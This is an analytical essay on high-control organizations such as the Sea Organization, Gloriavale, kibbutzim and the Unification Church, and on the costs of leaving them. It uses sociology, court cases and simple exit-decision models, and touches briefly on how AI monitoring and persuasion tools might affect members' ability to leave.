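# AI monitoring and the ability to leave high-control organizations

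## What is a high-control organization, and what does leaving one involve?

A high-control organization is a workplace, group or state that regulates much of its members' lives and penalizes or obstructs leaving. "Members" here means anyone under its control, including workers, believers, inmates and citizens. Such control varies in degree and long predates computers, but employers, religious leaders and governments can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch people, set their hours and talk to them. This raises the questions of whether these tools make leaving harder and whether a closed group could use them to keep its rule or beliefs unchanged for generations.

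Claire Headley's case is one example of what leaving can involve. She grew up in Scientology and joined the Sea Organization, the Church of Scientology's religious order, as a teenager in 1991. Judge O'Scannlain (2012) described the conditions there in *Claire Headley v. Church of Scientology Internat*, a US appeals court ruling on the lawsuit she later brought with her husband Marc. Each week she worked more than 100 hours, mostly at a 500-acre base in California, for her living expenses and $50. The Church censored her mail, monitored her phone calls and made her ask permission to use the internet. Guards watched members they suspected of wanting to leave. A senior leader told her that she had given up her right to go and that the order would bring her back if she tried. In 2005, soon after Marc had left, she got away during an escorted trip to an optometrist. Other members followed and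 approached her, but nobody harmed her and she did not go back.

The Headleys sued for forced labour and lost. The court found that they had had "innumerable opportunities to leave" because they lived outside the base, had access to vehicles and phones, and travelled often, and hundreds of other members had already left. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Headley v. Church of Scientology* (2013), faulted the court for failing to analyse the couple's claims fully. Access to vehicles and phones removed only some of the obstacles to leaving. Claire did not deny that she could have left sooner, but she said that she had no money to fall back on, knew nobody outside, had no idea where she would go, and wanted to stay in touch with Marc.

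### Total institutions

The sociologist Goffman, in *Extracts from Erving Goffman*, a selection that draws on his 1961 book *Asylums*, gave the most closed places a name: total institutions. In a total institution a large number of people in the same position live and work together, apart from the wider society for an appreciable time, under a formal administration. Most adults sleep, work and spend their free time in different places, with different people and under different authorities. A total institution removes those divisions, and Goffman listed four features that follow:

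- All of life goes on in one place under one central authority.
- Each member does everything in the company of a large batch of others, whom the authority treats alike.
- Officials schedule the whole day tightly, by explicit rules.
- The activities all belong to a single plan, which is supposed to serve the institution's official aims.

A small staff supervises a large body of inmates, and the staff typically go home at the end of a shift.

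Goffman sorted these places into five groups by purpose. Some care for people who seem harmless but unable to look after themselves, such as orphans and the elderly. Mental hospitals and leprosaria hold people who seem to pose an unintended threat. Prisons and prison camps protect the community from deliberate danger. Barracks, ships, boarding schools and work camps exist to carry out a task, and monasteries and convents serve as retreats from the world. Many people in these places have therefore broken no law, and some chose to enter.

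Newcomers to a total institution lose much of their former identity. They arrive with an idea of themselves that their life at home had supported, and the institution removes that support through a series of humiliations, which Goffman called the mortification of the self. He thought the process was systematic but often unintended. The abstract of *Characteristics of Total Institutions* (Goffman and Helmreich) describes a related effect called looping. The same people see a member in every part of his life, so they can check what he says about himself in one setting against how he behaves in another. In ordinary life nobody does this, because different people see him at work and at home. Anyone who privately means to leave while appearing loyal relies on keeping those audiences separate.

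Inmates still find unauthorized ways of getting what they want, which Goffman called secondary adjustments. Together, these practices make up the institution's "underlife". The hospital he studied had areas that were off limits to patients, areas under the usual staff authority, and "free places" where that authority was weaker and patients could relax. Most underlife has nothing to do with escape, but it provides the unwatched space and trusted company that a member planning to leave needs.

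The amount of underlife that survives in an institution depends on the kind of obedience it demands. Sundberg (2024), in *The Promise of Total Institutions in the Sociology of Organizations*, compared the French Foreign Legion with French Cistercian monasteries, interviewing 63 people in the Legion and 20 nuns and 15 monks in the monasteries. The Legion expects soldiers to carry out orders but cares little what they think of them. Legionnaires grumble constantly, and at one regiment some slip out through a hole in the fence while a friendly corporal signs them in for the night. Cistercian obedience extends to thoughts and feelings. The rule of silence limits private talk, and nuns must ask the abbess before speaking privately with one another. One nun who confided in a sister without permission believed that most of the others reported to the abbess. Sundberg concluded that the monasteries,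 especially the nuns' houses, offer poor conditions for an underlife. Soldiers and nuns differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of silence, but monks and nuns of the same order differ much less, and the pattern holds between them too. Whether members can talk without being reported seems to matter more to an underlife than fences do.

### Loyalty without walls

Many demanding organizations do not physically confine their members. The sociologist Lewis Coser called them greedy institutions in a 1974 book, later published in German as *Gierige Institutionen*. *Contemporary Greedy Institutions* (Egger de Campo, 2013) summarizes them as demanding undivided time and loyalty, which people give voluntarily in return for benefits that only loyal followers receive. Coser's cases included domestic servants, court Jews who served princes, and religious and political missionaries.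 Egger de Campo adds management consultants and live-in carers from Eastern Europe who look after old people around the clock.

Goffman's inmate is physically separated from society, while Coser's follower may move through it every day but have no time, friends or ambitions outside the group. The two ideas overlap in practice. The Sea Organization fits both because it had guards and motion detectors but also members who believed in the work. Greedy institutions can also compete for the same person. *The Military And the Family As Greedy Institutions* (1986) describes how the American armed forces demand frequent moves, separations and good conduct from spouses and children, which conflicts with the family's own demands. A competing institution such as the family gives a member somewhere else to belong, which may be why stricter groups try to control marriage.

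Coser's idea also explains why members can lose a lot by leaving even when nobody prevents it. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining from within "voice". A member's exit cost is everything they lose or risk by leaving, which in a greedy institution includes all the benefits that depended on loyalty.

### The word "cult" and the checklists

Many sociologists of religion write "new religious movement" instead of "cult" because, in everyday speech, "cult" implies fraud or danger before anyone has looked at the evidence. People also tend to apply the word to small, unfamiliar faiths while excusing the same practices in old ones, and it often comes with the disputed claim that such groups brainwash their members. Campaigners and many former members reply that a neutral term hides abuse.

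*Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (Dave, Stein and colleagues, 2022), a report for the charity the Family Survival Trust, shows why both sides have a point. It defines a cult as a group whose charismatic, authoritarian leader or leadership isolates, controls and exploits followers, so cults exploit people by definition. But the charity's survey of 105 people from 36 groups also recorded particular practices, which readers can judge without the label. Of those who answered each question, 85% said the group controlled whom they could see, 82% said it controlled what they wore, and 75% faced the loss of family or friends who stayed behind.

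The best-known checklist of such practices is the BITE model of Steven Hassan, an American counsellor and former member of the Unification Church. Its letters stand for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A list like this is useful to a worried relative, or to a member who has never seen the group's rules set out together. It also directs attention to what a group does rather than what it believes. But it can't be used to determine how strongly each practice affects people, how many practices make a group dangerous, or whether members freely accept the group's discipline. A Cistercian convent, for example, would score high for control of dress, speech, sexuality and thought, even though its nuns chose to take their vows.

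The answers also depend on who fills in the list. The Family Survival Trust campaigns for a change in the law, and its respondents were not a random sample of members, so its percentages cannot show how common these practices are. The same difficulty arose in *Pilgrim v Attorney-General*, a New Zealand court case about Gloriavale, an isolated Christian community of about 600 people. Chief Judge Inglis (2023) noted that most residents told a labour inspector they were happy with their situation, while many who had left called it employment or slavery. She thought experience had influenced the evidence on both sides.

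"High-control organization" is a plainer term than "cult". Whether it applies depends on how much of a person's life the organization regulates and what happens to people who try to leave. Outsiders can check both without judging the organization's doctrine.

### Six steps of leaving

Leaving for good takes more than walking out of the door. It helps to divide it into six steps, although people do not always take them in this order:

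1. thinking of leaving at all;
2. learning what lies outside;
3. planning in private;
4. having the means, such as money, documents and transport;
5. getting away safely;
6. having somewhere to go.

The Gloriavale evidence is strongest on the first two. Six women who grew up there asked the court to rule that they had been employees, and it did. A current resident, when asked whether she had understood that she could choose different work, answered, "I never really thought about it." The community's leader accepted that its schooling left children unequipped for the outside world, and that keeping them separate from it was part of a strategy to make them stay. Several of the women had also been taught that those who left would go to hell. One of them, Virginia Courage, called signing the community's lifelong commitment a "risk assessment" and not a free choice.

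Planning in private is hard where leaders read the mail, as in the Sea Organization, or where a confidant may be an informer. Members often lack the means to leave because the organization holds them. Gloriavale keeps a common purse, and it is hard to save much on $50 a week. On getting away safely, the Headley ruling found little evidence of physical force against members who had left, though outsiders tend to picture guards and pursuers. Having somewhere to go can affect whether a person stays out even after they have escaped. For a month or two after her escape, Claire Headley stayed in contact with the order to see whether she could leave by its formal procedure and keep her good standing, and she considered going back to do it.

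Some people skip most of these steps because the group throws them out. Gloriavale's leaders told a senior man who had questioned their teaching that he could either come back as "nobody" or leave. He left with his family.

A member who fails at any one step may stay, so removing a single obstacle can achieve very little. This partly explains why two courts described choice so differently. O'Scannlain gave most weight to the chances to get away. Inglis was deciding a different legal question, whether the women had been employees, and she considered their upbringing, schooling and fear. She placed them near the end of the spectrum where a person has little or no real choice about work. She also noted that 17 boys but only four girls had left Gloriavale at ages 15 to 17, which she took as support for the women's account of feeling trapped. The numbers are small and do not identify the cause,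 but the road out was the same for both, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference. RNZ's *Gloriavale employment case* reported that Rose Standtrue, one of the women, who left on her own in 2021, told the court she "wasn't allowed to leave".

### Testing the definition

A Cistercian monastery is a total institution by Goffman's account, and its members promise to stay in one community for life. It is only a borderline high-control organization, because the nuns and monks chose to make that promise and the police will not bring them back if they break it. Leaving is still hard for someone who has spent forty years there and owns nothing.

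An army is a high-control organization for the length of a soldier's contract. It punishes desertion during that time but lets soldiers leave afterward. Foreign Legion recruits, for example, sign for five years and need permission to leave the base in the evening.

An ordinary warehouse is not a high-control organization, even if software times every task, because its workers go home after the shift and can resign. That changes when the employer also controls a worker's visa, housing, debts or identity papers. A worker who loses the job may then also lose a home and the right to stay in the country. This worker's situation is closer to that of the inmates of Goffman's work camps than to that of a colleague on the same shift who is free to quit.

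Gloriavale is clearly a high-control organization, although its members can physically leave. Its leaders direct work, property and schooling, and a woman who goes usually leaves her whole family behind. Most of its residents are children, who never chose to join. A congregation with strict doctrine and demanding rules is not a high-control organization if its former members keep their relatives and jobs.

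A closed state such as North Korea, which treats unauthorized departure as a crime and guards its borders, is the most complete case of a high-control organization. It fits Goffman's model poorly, though, because most citizens live in family homes rather than in batches. It also has no larger society around it, as a sect or warehouse does, with police and courts to which a person can run, so people who leave need another country to take them in.

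### Where AI tools come in

Three kinds of AI tool could affect these steps. Monitoring tools collect and sort records of where members go, what they do and whom they talk to, which could make it harder to plan in private or get away safely. Scheduling tools assign tasks, shifts and sometimes pay, so they could affect whether a member has the time and money to prepare. Persuasion tools, such as a chatbot that answers doubts in the organization's own terms, could have the earliest effect, by influencing whether a member thinks of leaving and what she believes life outside is like.

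## How do organizations make leaving costly?

Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* argues that when firms, parties and other organizations decline, their members can leave or complain. Leaving often takes less effort than complaining, so the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organization loses the critics who might have repaired it. In chapter 7, Hirschman explained that some of them stay anyway out of loyalty, a special attachment to the organization.

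### Loyalty, initiation and penalties

If an organization declines steadily, a member with no loyalty eventually leaves. A loyal member stays past that point, grows unhappy and complains harder. If the decline continues, she threatens to leave, and leaves only later. Loyalty therefore delays exit and gives complaints time to work. The threat matters a great deal because leaders who ignore a member's complaints may listen if she can leave.

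A severe initiation may change when members complain. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who had gone through an embarrassing test to join a discussion group rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had got in easily. People who have gone through a lot to join something do not like to admit that it was for nothing. Hirschman reasoned that such members would be slow to notice a decline and complain late. Once they could no longer deny the decline, they would complain more forcefully than others, to prove that they had been right to join. His book proposed an experiment to test this conjecture but reported no results.

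Severe penalties for leaving range from the loss of lifelong friends to the loss of a livelihood or even of life. Members who face them may not even threaten to leave, because the organization might punish the threat as it would punish the act. They then have no leverage when they complain. Hirschman thought that what an organization demands of people who join mattered too. A family or nation demands nothing of those born into it, and they may feel entitled to complain even though they can hardly leave. A gang or totalitarian party demands a lot of people who join and severely punishes those who leave. It can keep members from both leaving and complaining, so its leaders get no warning that something is wrong. Second-generation members of a closed religious group belong by birth, as citizens do, but their leaders may treat complaint as disloyalty, as Gloriavale's do.

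Hirschman acknowledged in a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, that his 1970 model treated exit as generally costless unless the member was loyal. That assumption fails for a high-control organization, whose leaders help to determine how costly leaving is. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a costly decision that leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is also costly, but it gives members a share of the surplus that the organization gains by keeping them. Members for whom leaving is too costly therefore have little to bargain with, since the leaders can keep them without conceding anything.

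### Three kinds of loss

A member may lose her job, her family and her hope of heaven on the same day, but outsiders can do something about only some of these losses. The political philosopher Brian Barry sorted exit costs into three kinds in his 2001 book *Culture and Equality*:

- **Intrinsic costs** follow from no longer belonging. A Catholic who is excommunicated but still believes loses the sacraments, and no government can replace them.
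- **Associative costs** come from things that other people have a right to do. Former friends may refuse to eat with someone who has left, and the state cannot order them to be friendly.
- **External costs** are losses that the group has no right to impose, as when an employer sacks a man because his church has expelled him. The state can forbid these or make the group pay compensation.

Barry allowed groups to run themselves by illiberal rules, provided that people who leave or are expelled do not suffer "gratuitous losses" (part of his book is reprinted in Matravers and Pike's 2003 *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*). He complained that many defenders of group autonomy praise the right of exit without insisting that people can actually use it. He compared this to the Peace of Augsburg, the 1555 religious settlement in the Holy Roman Empire. Subjects who rejected their prince's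 religion could emigrate, but they first had to pay off their debts to him, which some could not do. A tied worker who owes her employer for her recruitment is in much the same position today.

Communal property is harder to classify because members arguably accept it when they join. Hutterites, an Anabaptist people who farm in colonies, own their assets in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two men whose colony had expelled them sued for a share, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused, upholding the group's religious autonomy. Someone who grew up in a colony and worked there for decades may have no other savings, so this rule can make it very hard for them to start again.

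Shunning is also hard to fit into Barry's categories. Barry would count most of the loss of family and friends who stay behind as associative, and so as lawful. But if leaders order relatives to cut off a man who has left, and threaten to expel them too, the relatives are hardly choosing their own company. The order also works only if the leaders can find out who still phones him, so how much he loses depends partly on how well they can watch the people who remain.

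The penalty for leaving can also depend on when a person leaves. The Amish, another Anabaptist people, release their children from church rules at 16, and the teenagers have a year or more to try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptized. Anyone who declines has broken no vow and usually escapes the shunning that a baptized member would face. Mazie (2005) argued in *Consenting Adults?* that political theorists who favour leaving such groups alone vastly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires. A year of freedom does not give teenagers the secondary schooling that most Amish children miss, or a family outside the community.

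### Commitment, sacrifice and indoctrination

Groups can arrange daily life to make leaving hard long before anyone considers it. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied how utopian communities in nineteenth-century America did this. Her 1968 paper *Commitment and Social Organization* describes three kinds of commitment, each of which rests on two processes.

| Commitment | What it binds the member to | Processes | Examples |
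|---|---|---|---|
| Continuance | A role in the group | Sacrifice and investment | Giving up alcohol or sex; handing over property for good |
| Cohesion | Other members | Renunciation and communion | Cutting outside ties; shared work, meals and ritual |
| Control | The group's norms | Mortification and surrender | Public confession; obedience to a leader |

Investment makes leaving costly because a member who has handed over her savings cannot take them with her. Sacrifice works more like Hirschman's severe initiation. Kanter thought that people value something more when they have given up more for it, because they want their beliefs to fit the sacrifices they have already made. Renunciation removes friends who might have given a departing member somewhere to stay. Mortification is the process Goffman described, except that people in a commune may submit to it willingly. The same practices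 also gave members things worth having. Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, a discussion of Kanter's 1972 book, mentions an orderly life and a strong sense of brotherhood. Losing these also makes leaving harder, although nobody imposed the loss as a punishment.

Kanter found that the use of these strategies generally distinguished the communities that endured from those that soon collapsed. The comparison cannot show that the strategies caused the difference. Devoted founders might both accept harsh rules and stay for life, and a community that survives has more time to develop customs.

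In 1992, the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that a group might gain from rules that seem to produce nothing, such as odd clothing, strict diets or bans on ordinary entertainment. He reasoned that many groups depend on their members' effort but attract people who want the benefits without contributing, and that a conspicuous prohibition keeps those people out (Oxford University Press blog, 2013).

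This can leave the members who stay better off. For example, suppose membership is worth 30 to a half-hearted member and 60 to a devoted one. The group then requires distinctive dress, which makes each member lose jobs and friendships worth 40. The half-hearted members leave, because 30 is less than 40. With only devoted members left, worship and mutual aid improve, and membership becomes worth 110 to each. Subtracting the 40 leaves each with 70, up from 60.

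In *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested in a laboratory whether sacrifice raises cooperation. Subjects divided money between a private account and a common pot that benefited their whole group, and they could choose to join groups where the private account paid less. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, and the people who joined put more into the pot. Sacrifice can therefore raise cooperation without any shared faith or identity. The experiment is less informative about how groups trap people, because its subjects did not risk losing their jobs or families.

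Prohibitions make leaving harder mainly when they do lasting damage to a person's other options. A member can take off a robe on the day she leaves, so the robe by itself gives her no reason to stay. A prison gang's tattoo, the blog post's example, stays on a man after he leaves. Missed schooling, years without a recorded job and friendships that ended long ago also still affect people after they leave. Iannaccone's theory does not establish why leaders adopt a rule, and most believers would give other reasons for their diet or dress.

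The members Iannaccone describes weigh gains and losses clearly, whereas the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki was interested in people whose judgement the group had altered. In a 1998 paper he proposed "exit cost analysis" as a new way to study brainwashing, which scholars had mostly debated as a question of recruitment. He quoted his colleague Stephen Kent's view that brainwashing is useful for retaining members rather than recruiting them. On this account, indoctrination makes leaving psychologically harder, until a person may want to go but feel unable to, even when nobody is physically stopping them. The approach suits second-generation members better than older theories did, because those members never went through a conversion.

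Critics asked how anyone could measure the feeling of being trapped. They said Zablocki needed to show, at a minimum, that converts to totalist groups, which claim authority over the whole of life, find it harder to leave than people committed to other world views. Without that comparison, a researcher can read any decision to stay as a sign of indoctrination. Claire Headley, for example, lacked money and outside contacts, which could have kept even someone who was not indoctrinated from leaving. Her long stay therefore does not show how much her beliefs contributed.

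### What held people in the kibbutz

The best measurements of an exit cost come from communities that let members leave freely. Kibbutzim are Israeli communes that traditionally shared all income equally. The first dates from 1910, and by 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members. Members owned nothing privately, not even a house, and gave up any share in the common property if they left. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, asked why productive people stayed when they could earn more elsewhere. He told Stanford Magazine that people who left could take their skills with them but not their houses.

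In his model, the kibbutz is a form of insurance. Young people join before they know how much they will be able to earn, and equal sharing protects them if they turn out to earn little. Later the high earners find out that they are subsidizing the others. Suppose that half the members could earn 100 outside and half could earn 60, and that the common property is worth W to each person who stays. Equal sharing gives everyone 80 + W. High earners stay only if that is at least 100, so the insurance survives only if W is at least 20.

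Testing this requires kibbutzim that differ in wealth for reasons unrelated to how much their members want to stay. For decades their wealth hardly differed, because the movement pooled debts and kept living standards similar. During the 1970s and 1980s many borrowed heavily to enlarge apartments, so that children could live with their parents, and to improve dining halls and swimming pools. High inflation made the loans easy to repay. In 1985 the government's anti-inflation programme linked loans to prices and raised interest rates, and some kibbutzim ended up owing far more than others because of exactly when they had borrowed. Bank shares crashed, and an investment adviser used by many kibbutzim went bankrupt. New regulations then ended the mutual guarantees, so each kibbutz had to live on its own wealth. Abramitzky used the crisis as a natural experiment, an event that divides similar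 groups largely by luck.

He collected records on 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total, leaving out religious ones and those that had not yet settled how equally to share. While all of them still practised equal sharing, the wealthier ones lost fewer people. Each one-point rise in a four-point credit rating was associated with an exit rate 0.89 percentage points lower, or 0.57 points lower after he adjusted for age, size and other differences. Support for socialist parties, his measure of ideology in this test, had no clear relation to exit.

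To find out who left, he used a separate sample of 4% of Israel's population, for whom the statistics bureau had linked census answers from 1983 and 1995. More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between those years. Having at least a high school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points, and having a highly skilled occupation raised it by more than 8. Low-skilled members were over 9 points less likely to leave. Most leavers were between 20 and 40. Once in the city, they earned more than otherwise similar people who had always lived there.

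Wealth also affected how far the kibbutzim later moved away from equality. An increase of one standard deviation in Abramitzky's wealth score, a typical gap between kibbutzim, was associated with a rise in the chance of keeping full equal sharing from about 14% to 26%. Ideology mattered less, accounting on its own for 6% of the variation in equality, compared with 14% for wealth alone.

The census data did not show which kibbutz each person came from, so Abramitzky could not check directly whether skilled members in particular stayed where the common property was worth more. A kibbutz's finances also depended partly on how well it had managed its money, not just on luck. Still, the crisis makes this study better evidence of a cause than Kanter's comparison of communes, and the results are consistent with the model.

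A rich kibbutz kept its members without censoring letters or sending anyone after them, because staying was worth more than leaving. A low exit rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an organization is abusing its members. Close observation can also push people out as well as keep them in. Neighbours on a kibbutz worked, ate and raised children together, so shirking was easy to see. The study cites a veteran of the first kibbutz, who recalled that nobody said a word to one man who shirked, but the atmosphere in the dining hall was such that he left the next morning.

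### The decision to try

Abramitzky's members could simply go. Where the organization tries to stop people, a member who wants to leave also has to consider the chance of failing. A simple rule from the economics of risk describes her choice. She tries to leave if

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qP* > *K*

where *q* is the chance that the organization catches her, *B* is what she gains by getting out, *P* is the penalty if it catches her, and *K* is the fixed cost of trying, such as a bus fare or a bribe, which she pays either way. Barry's intrinsic and associative costs mostly reduce *B*, because she bears them even if she succeeds.

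Let *B* be 100, *P* 200 and *K* 10. If the organization catches one person in ten, the left side is 90 − 20 = 70, well above 10, and she goes. If it catches four in ten, the left side is 60 − 80 = −20, and she stays. Rearranging the rule gives the point at which she changes her mind:

*q* < (*B* − *K*) / (*B* + *P*) = 90 / 300 = 0.3

Better detection reversed her decision without any increase in the penalty. To deter her while still catching only one person in ten, the organization would have had to raise the penalty from 200 to at least 800. Harsher punishments can attract police, journalists and courts, so leaders who worry about outsiders may prefer to improve detection.

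The threshold varies with the member's situation:

| Situation | *B* | *P* | *K* | She tries if *q* is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 100 | 200 | 10 | 0.30 |
| No penalty | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Penalty doubled | 100 | 400 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Leaving costs more to arrange | 100 | 200 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Much more to gain | 400 | 200 | 10 | 0.65 |

If failing carries no penalty, she tries to leave unless she is almost certain to fail. Making failure more likely through monitoring therefore does little to deter an ordinary warehouse worker who can resign, but much more to deter a tied worker whose employer can have her deported. The last row suggests that as detection improves, people with moderate reasons for leaving stop trying first, while the desperate keep trying.

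The rule also helps explain Hirschman's point about threats. A member who announces that she may leave tells the organization whom to watch, which raises her own *q*. If that makes trying to leave no longer worthwhile, her threat is not credible.

Her decision depends on what she believes *q* to be. Leaders can deter members by convincing them that software detects everything, even if it detects very little. Secret monitoring catches people but doesn't deter them until members learn of it. The rule also treats leaving as a single gamble, although a real member can wait, save money, make a friend outside or try again after a failure.

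The rule also leaves out where her values come from. A woman who believes that leavers go to hell may put *B* below zero, and then no chance of success is high enough to make her try, so the organization can keep her without guards. The rule doesn't show what happens to other people either. Suppose the member in the starting case expects that if she escapes, the group will punish her sister, which would be as bad for her as losing 80. Her gain from escaping falls from 100 to 20. Even with only one chance in ten of being caught, the left side is now 18 − 20 = −2, and she stays.

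## How often do people leave closed groups, and what makes them go?

Most people who join a demanding religious group do not stay long, at least in the groups that sociologists have counted. The best-documented case is the Unification Church, whose followers became known as Moonies after its founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s, the Church gave the sociologist Eileen Barker a full list of its British members. With independent funding, she interviewed a random sample of them, often for eight hours or more each, and lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

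In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes tracking more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a 1984 review of her research in The Spectator, 10% of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

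The Church kept about 4% of workshop volunteers for two years, but about 40% of the people who joined for more than a week. A retention rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know who was counted. Neither figure includes people who only met a member in the street or visited a centre, and the share of them who became members must have been lower.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), an American study, found much the same at the recruitment stage. It followed 104 potential converts through a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. In Britain, the sociologist James Beckford estimated that about 75% of recruits left within a year of joining, which he called a "revolving door". That is faster than Barker's figures suggest, perhaps because he and Barker counted recruits differently.

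High turnover also explains why outsiders overestimated the Church's size. When Barker said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners called in, and one campaigner protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker and the campaigner could both have been right, since most of those hundreds would have left. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimated that the Church had no more than 10,000 full-time members across the West at any time, although 30,000 or more people may have passed through during the 1970s. Neither side had much reason to publicize this turnover. Barker points out in *New Religious Movements* that movements do not like to advertise how many members they have disappointed, and their opponents were arguing that members could not leave.

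### The brainwashing dispute

The strongest form of the brainwashing thesis held that such groups used techniques recruits could hardly resist and could not undo by themselves. Some parents acted on this idea by paying "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of pounds or dollars, to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. In 1995 an English jury acquitted a man who admitted trying to snatch a 23-year-old Scientologist against her will. His lawyer had argued that the group might already have removed her free will.

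Barker's figures are very hard to reconcile with that version of the thesis. Nine in ten people who attended the workshop didn't join, and most of those who did join eventually left without a rescuer. Many parents were therefore paying to kidnap someone who would probably have left anyway. Barker also found that people who returned to the movement after deprogramming were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

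Defenders of the thesis replied that no serious advocate had claimed the techniques worked on everyone. They thought it remarkable that a short workshop could turn 4% of attendees into full-time members. By comparison, they said, only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies answered his call to come forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. They also argued that a group that fails to recruit most people can still hold on to those it does recruit. This moved the argument from joining to staying, which had been the focus of Zablocki's exit cost analysis.

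Early turnover is a poor guide to how often long-standing members leave. Suppose 100 people join a group. Eighty are loosely attached, and each has a 75% chance of leaving each year. The other 20 are committed, and each has a 5% chance.

| Year | Members at the start | Number who leave | Share who leave |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 2 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 3 | 23 | 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 10% |

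A closed group can seem harder to leave each year even if no member has become more committed, because the loosely attached members leave first. Leaving may also become harder for each person. CREST's *How beliefs may come and go*, from a British centre for security research, notes that most groups have high turnover, but that members who stay may marry, have children and make a home in the group, and fall out with old friends. Either process lowers the exit rate over time, so researchers cannot tell them apart from overall turnover alone.

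Barker's figures refute the claim that recruitment techniques were irresistible and their effects irreversible. They don't show how hard it was to leave after ten years as a member.

### What comes before leaving

Wright (1987), in *Leaving Cults*, compared 45 people who had left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God voluntarily with 45 who were still members. The two sets of people were similar in age, sex and earlier religion, so those traits do not explain who left. Hardly any of them said they had been brainwashed. The leavers generally described one of four developments:

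- their isolation from the outside world had broken down;
- they had formed a close relationship with one other person, which conflicted with communal life;
- the group was failing to change the world as it had promised;
- the group's actions did not match its ideals.

The evidence on outside ties is better than most, because Galanter tested people during the workshops rather than years later. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside than those who dropped out late in the series, although both groups believed in the Church's creed and felt attached to it equally. Studies of leaving agree with this finding about joining. Wright and a colleague concluded in 1986 that parents' disapproval was the most important factor in voluntary departures. The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult*, by the religion scholar Suzanne Newcombe, cites research in which former members said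 that close family bonds outside had mattered. Newcombe advises relatives to keep in touch, even if only at birthdays and Christmas, and not to tell an enthusiastic new member that she has joined a cult. Parents' disapproval may help only if they and the member are still on speaking terms.

Disillusion with leaders often builds on earlier disappointments. In a 1987 study of 40 former members of various groups, Jacobs found that their bonds with other members weakened before their attachment to the leader did. Many complained that the leader had degraded or rejected them, or that his affection had turned out to be false.

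Ordinary hardship can also make people leave. Beckford's interviews with 26 former Unification Church members suggested that they left because they were tired, badly fed, sick of constant fundraising and resentful of leaders who lived better than they did, rather than because their beliefs had changed. Most had suppressed doubts for a long time, then suddenly decided to leave after a chance conversation, a bout of homesickness or a taste of unfamiliar freedom.

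The sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, described leaving as a more gradual process in her 1988 book *Becoming an Ex*. People begin to doubt, look at alternatives, reach a turning point and then build a new identity as someone who has left. Beckford warned against assuming that former Moonies were like former nuns, because many of his informants had nightmares and other frightening experiences after leaving. The two accounts are still compatible, since a sudden decision can follow years of doubt.

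A partner can affect several of these steps at once. A member can confide in a partner, and a partner who leaves first gives the member a reason to follow and perhaps somewhere to live. Claire Headley left the Sea Organization soon after her husband. A partner who remains devoted to the group makes leaving harder.

Almost all of this evidence comes from people explaining their own past decisions. Barker noted that accounts of joining and leaving become more selective over time, and that few studies used comparison groups. Different researchers studying different movements have found the same causes, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has reliably measured which cause matters most.

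### People born into the group

Second-generation members of the Unification Church were no more likely to stay than converts, even though they had no earlier life to go back to, while converts may still have friends, qualifications or relatives from theirs. Barker reports that a large majority of the church's first cohort of children have left. This also counts against the idea that long exposure makes a group's influence irreversible, because they had been exposed to its teaching since childhood.

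Figures for other groups are less reliable. Gordey (2008), in *Religious Disaffiliation of the Second-Generation from Alternative Religious Groups*, describes a disagreement over how well the Children of God, later called The Family, kept its young people. Two researchers wrote in 1994 that it had been very successful, while accepting that as many as 2,000 people had left in five years. A third found in 2000 that relatively few of those born in the 1970s remained. Nobody can calculate the true rate because the group did not register some of its early births.

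A group can lose most of its children and still consist mainly of people born into it. According to Barker's undated chapter, two-thirds of The Family's members are second- or third-generation. Its couples had an average of 4.5 children in 1990. If 60% of those children left, 1.8 per couple would remain, nearly enough to replace their parents.

To find out why second-generation members go, Gordey analysed seven autobiographical books by people who had grown up in groups ranging from early Mormonism to The Family. Four factors emerged:

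- physical, sexual, emotional or spiritual abuse;
- harm to family life and schooling;
- contact with outsiders;
- hypocrisy among leaders.

Gordey suggested that at least three factors have to be present to explain an exit. Unsupervised friendships seemed to matter more than contact the group arranged. Children in The Family met many strangers while handing out its literature, but this did not appear to make them leave.

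The sample is small and includes only people who got out and wrote a book. The police removed one of them, so she did not choose to leave. Children who suffered the same abuse but stayed are not in the sample, so the study cannot show that abuse makes exit more likely. It does suggest that children are held back by isolation, lack of money, lack of outside help, continuing faith and fear of supernatural punishment.

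### How people leave, and what shunning costs them

Some people leave in secret, some announce that they are going, some gradually stop taking part, and some are expelled. The sociologist David Bromley distinguished people who negotiate their departure with leaders from apostates, who leave without consent and join the group's opponents. Apostates attract the most attention but may not be typical. Langone (2005) describes a survey of about 300 former members in which 60% had left without outside intervention and 9% had been expelled.

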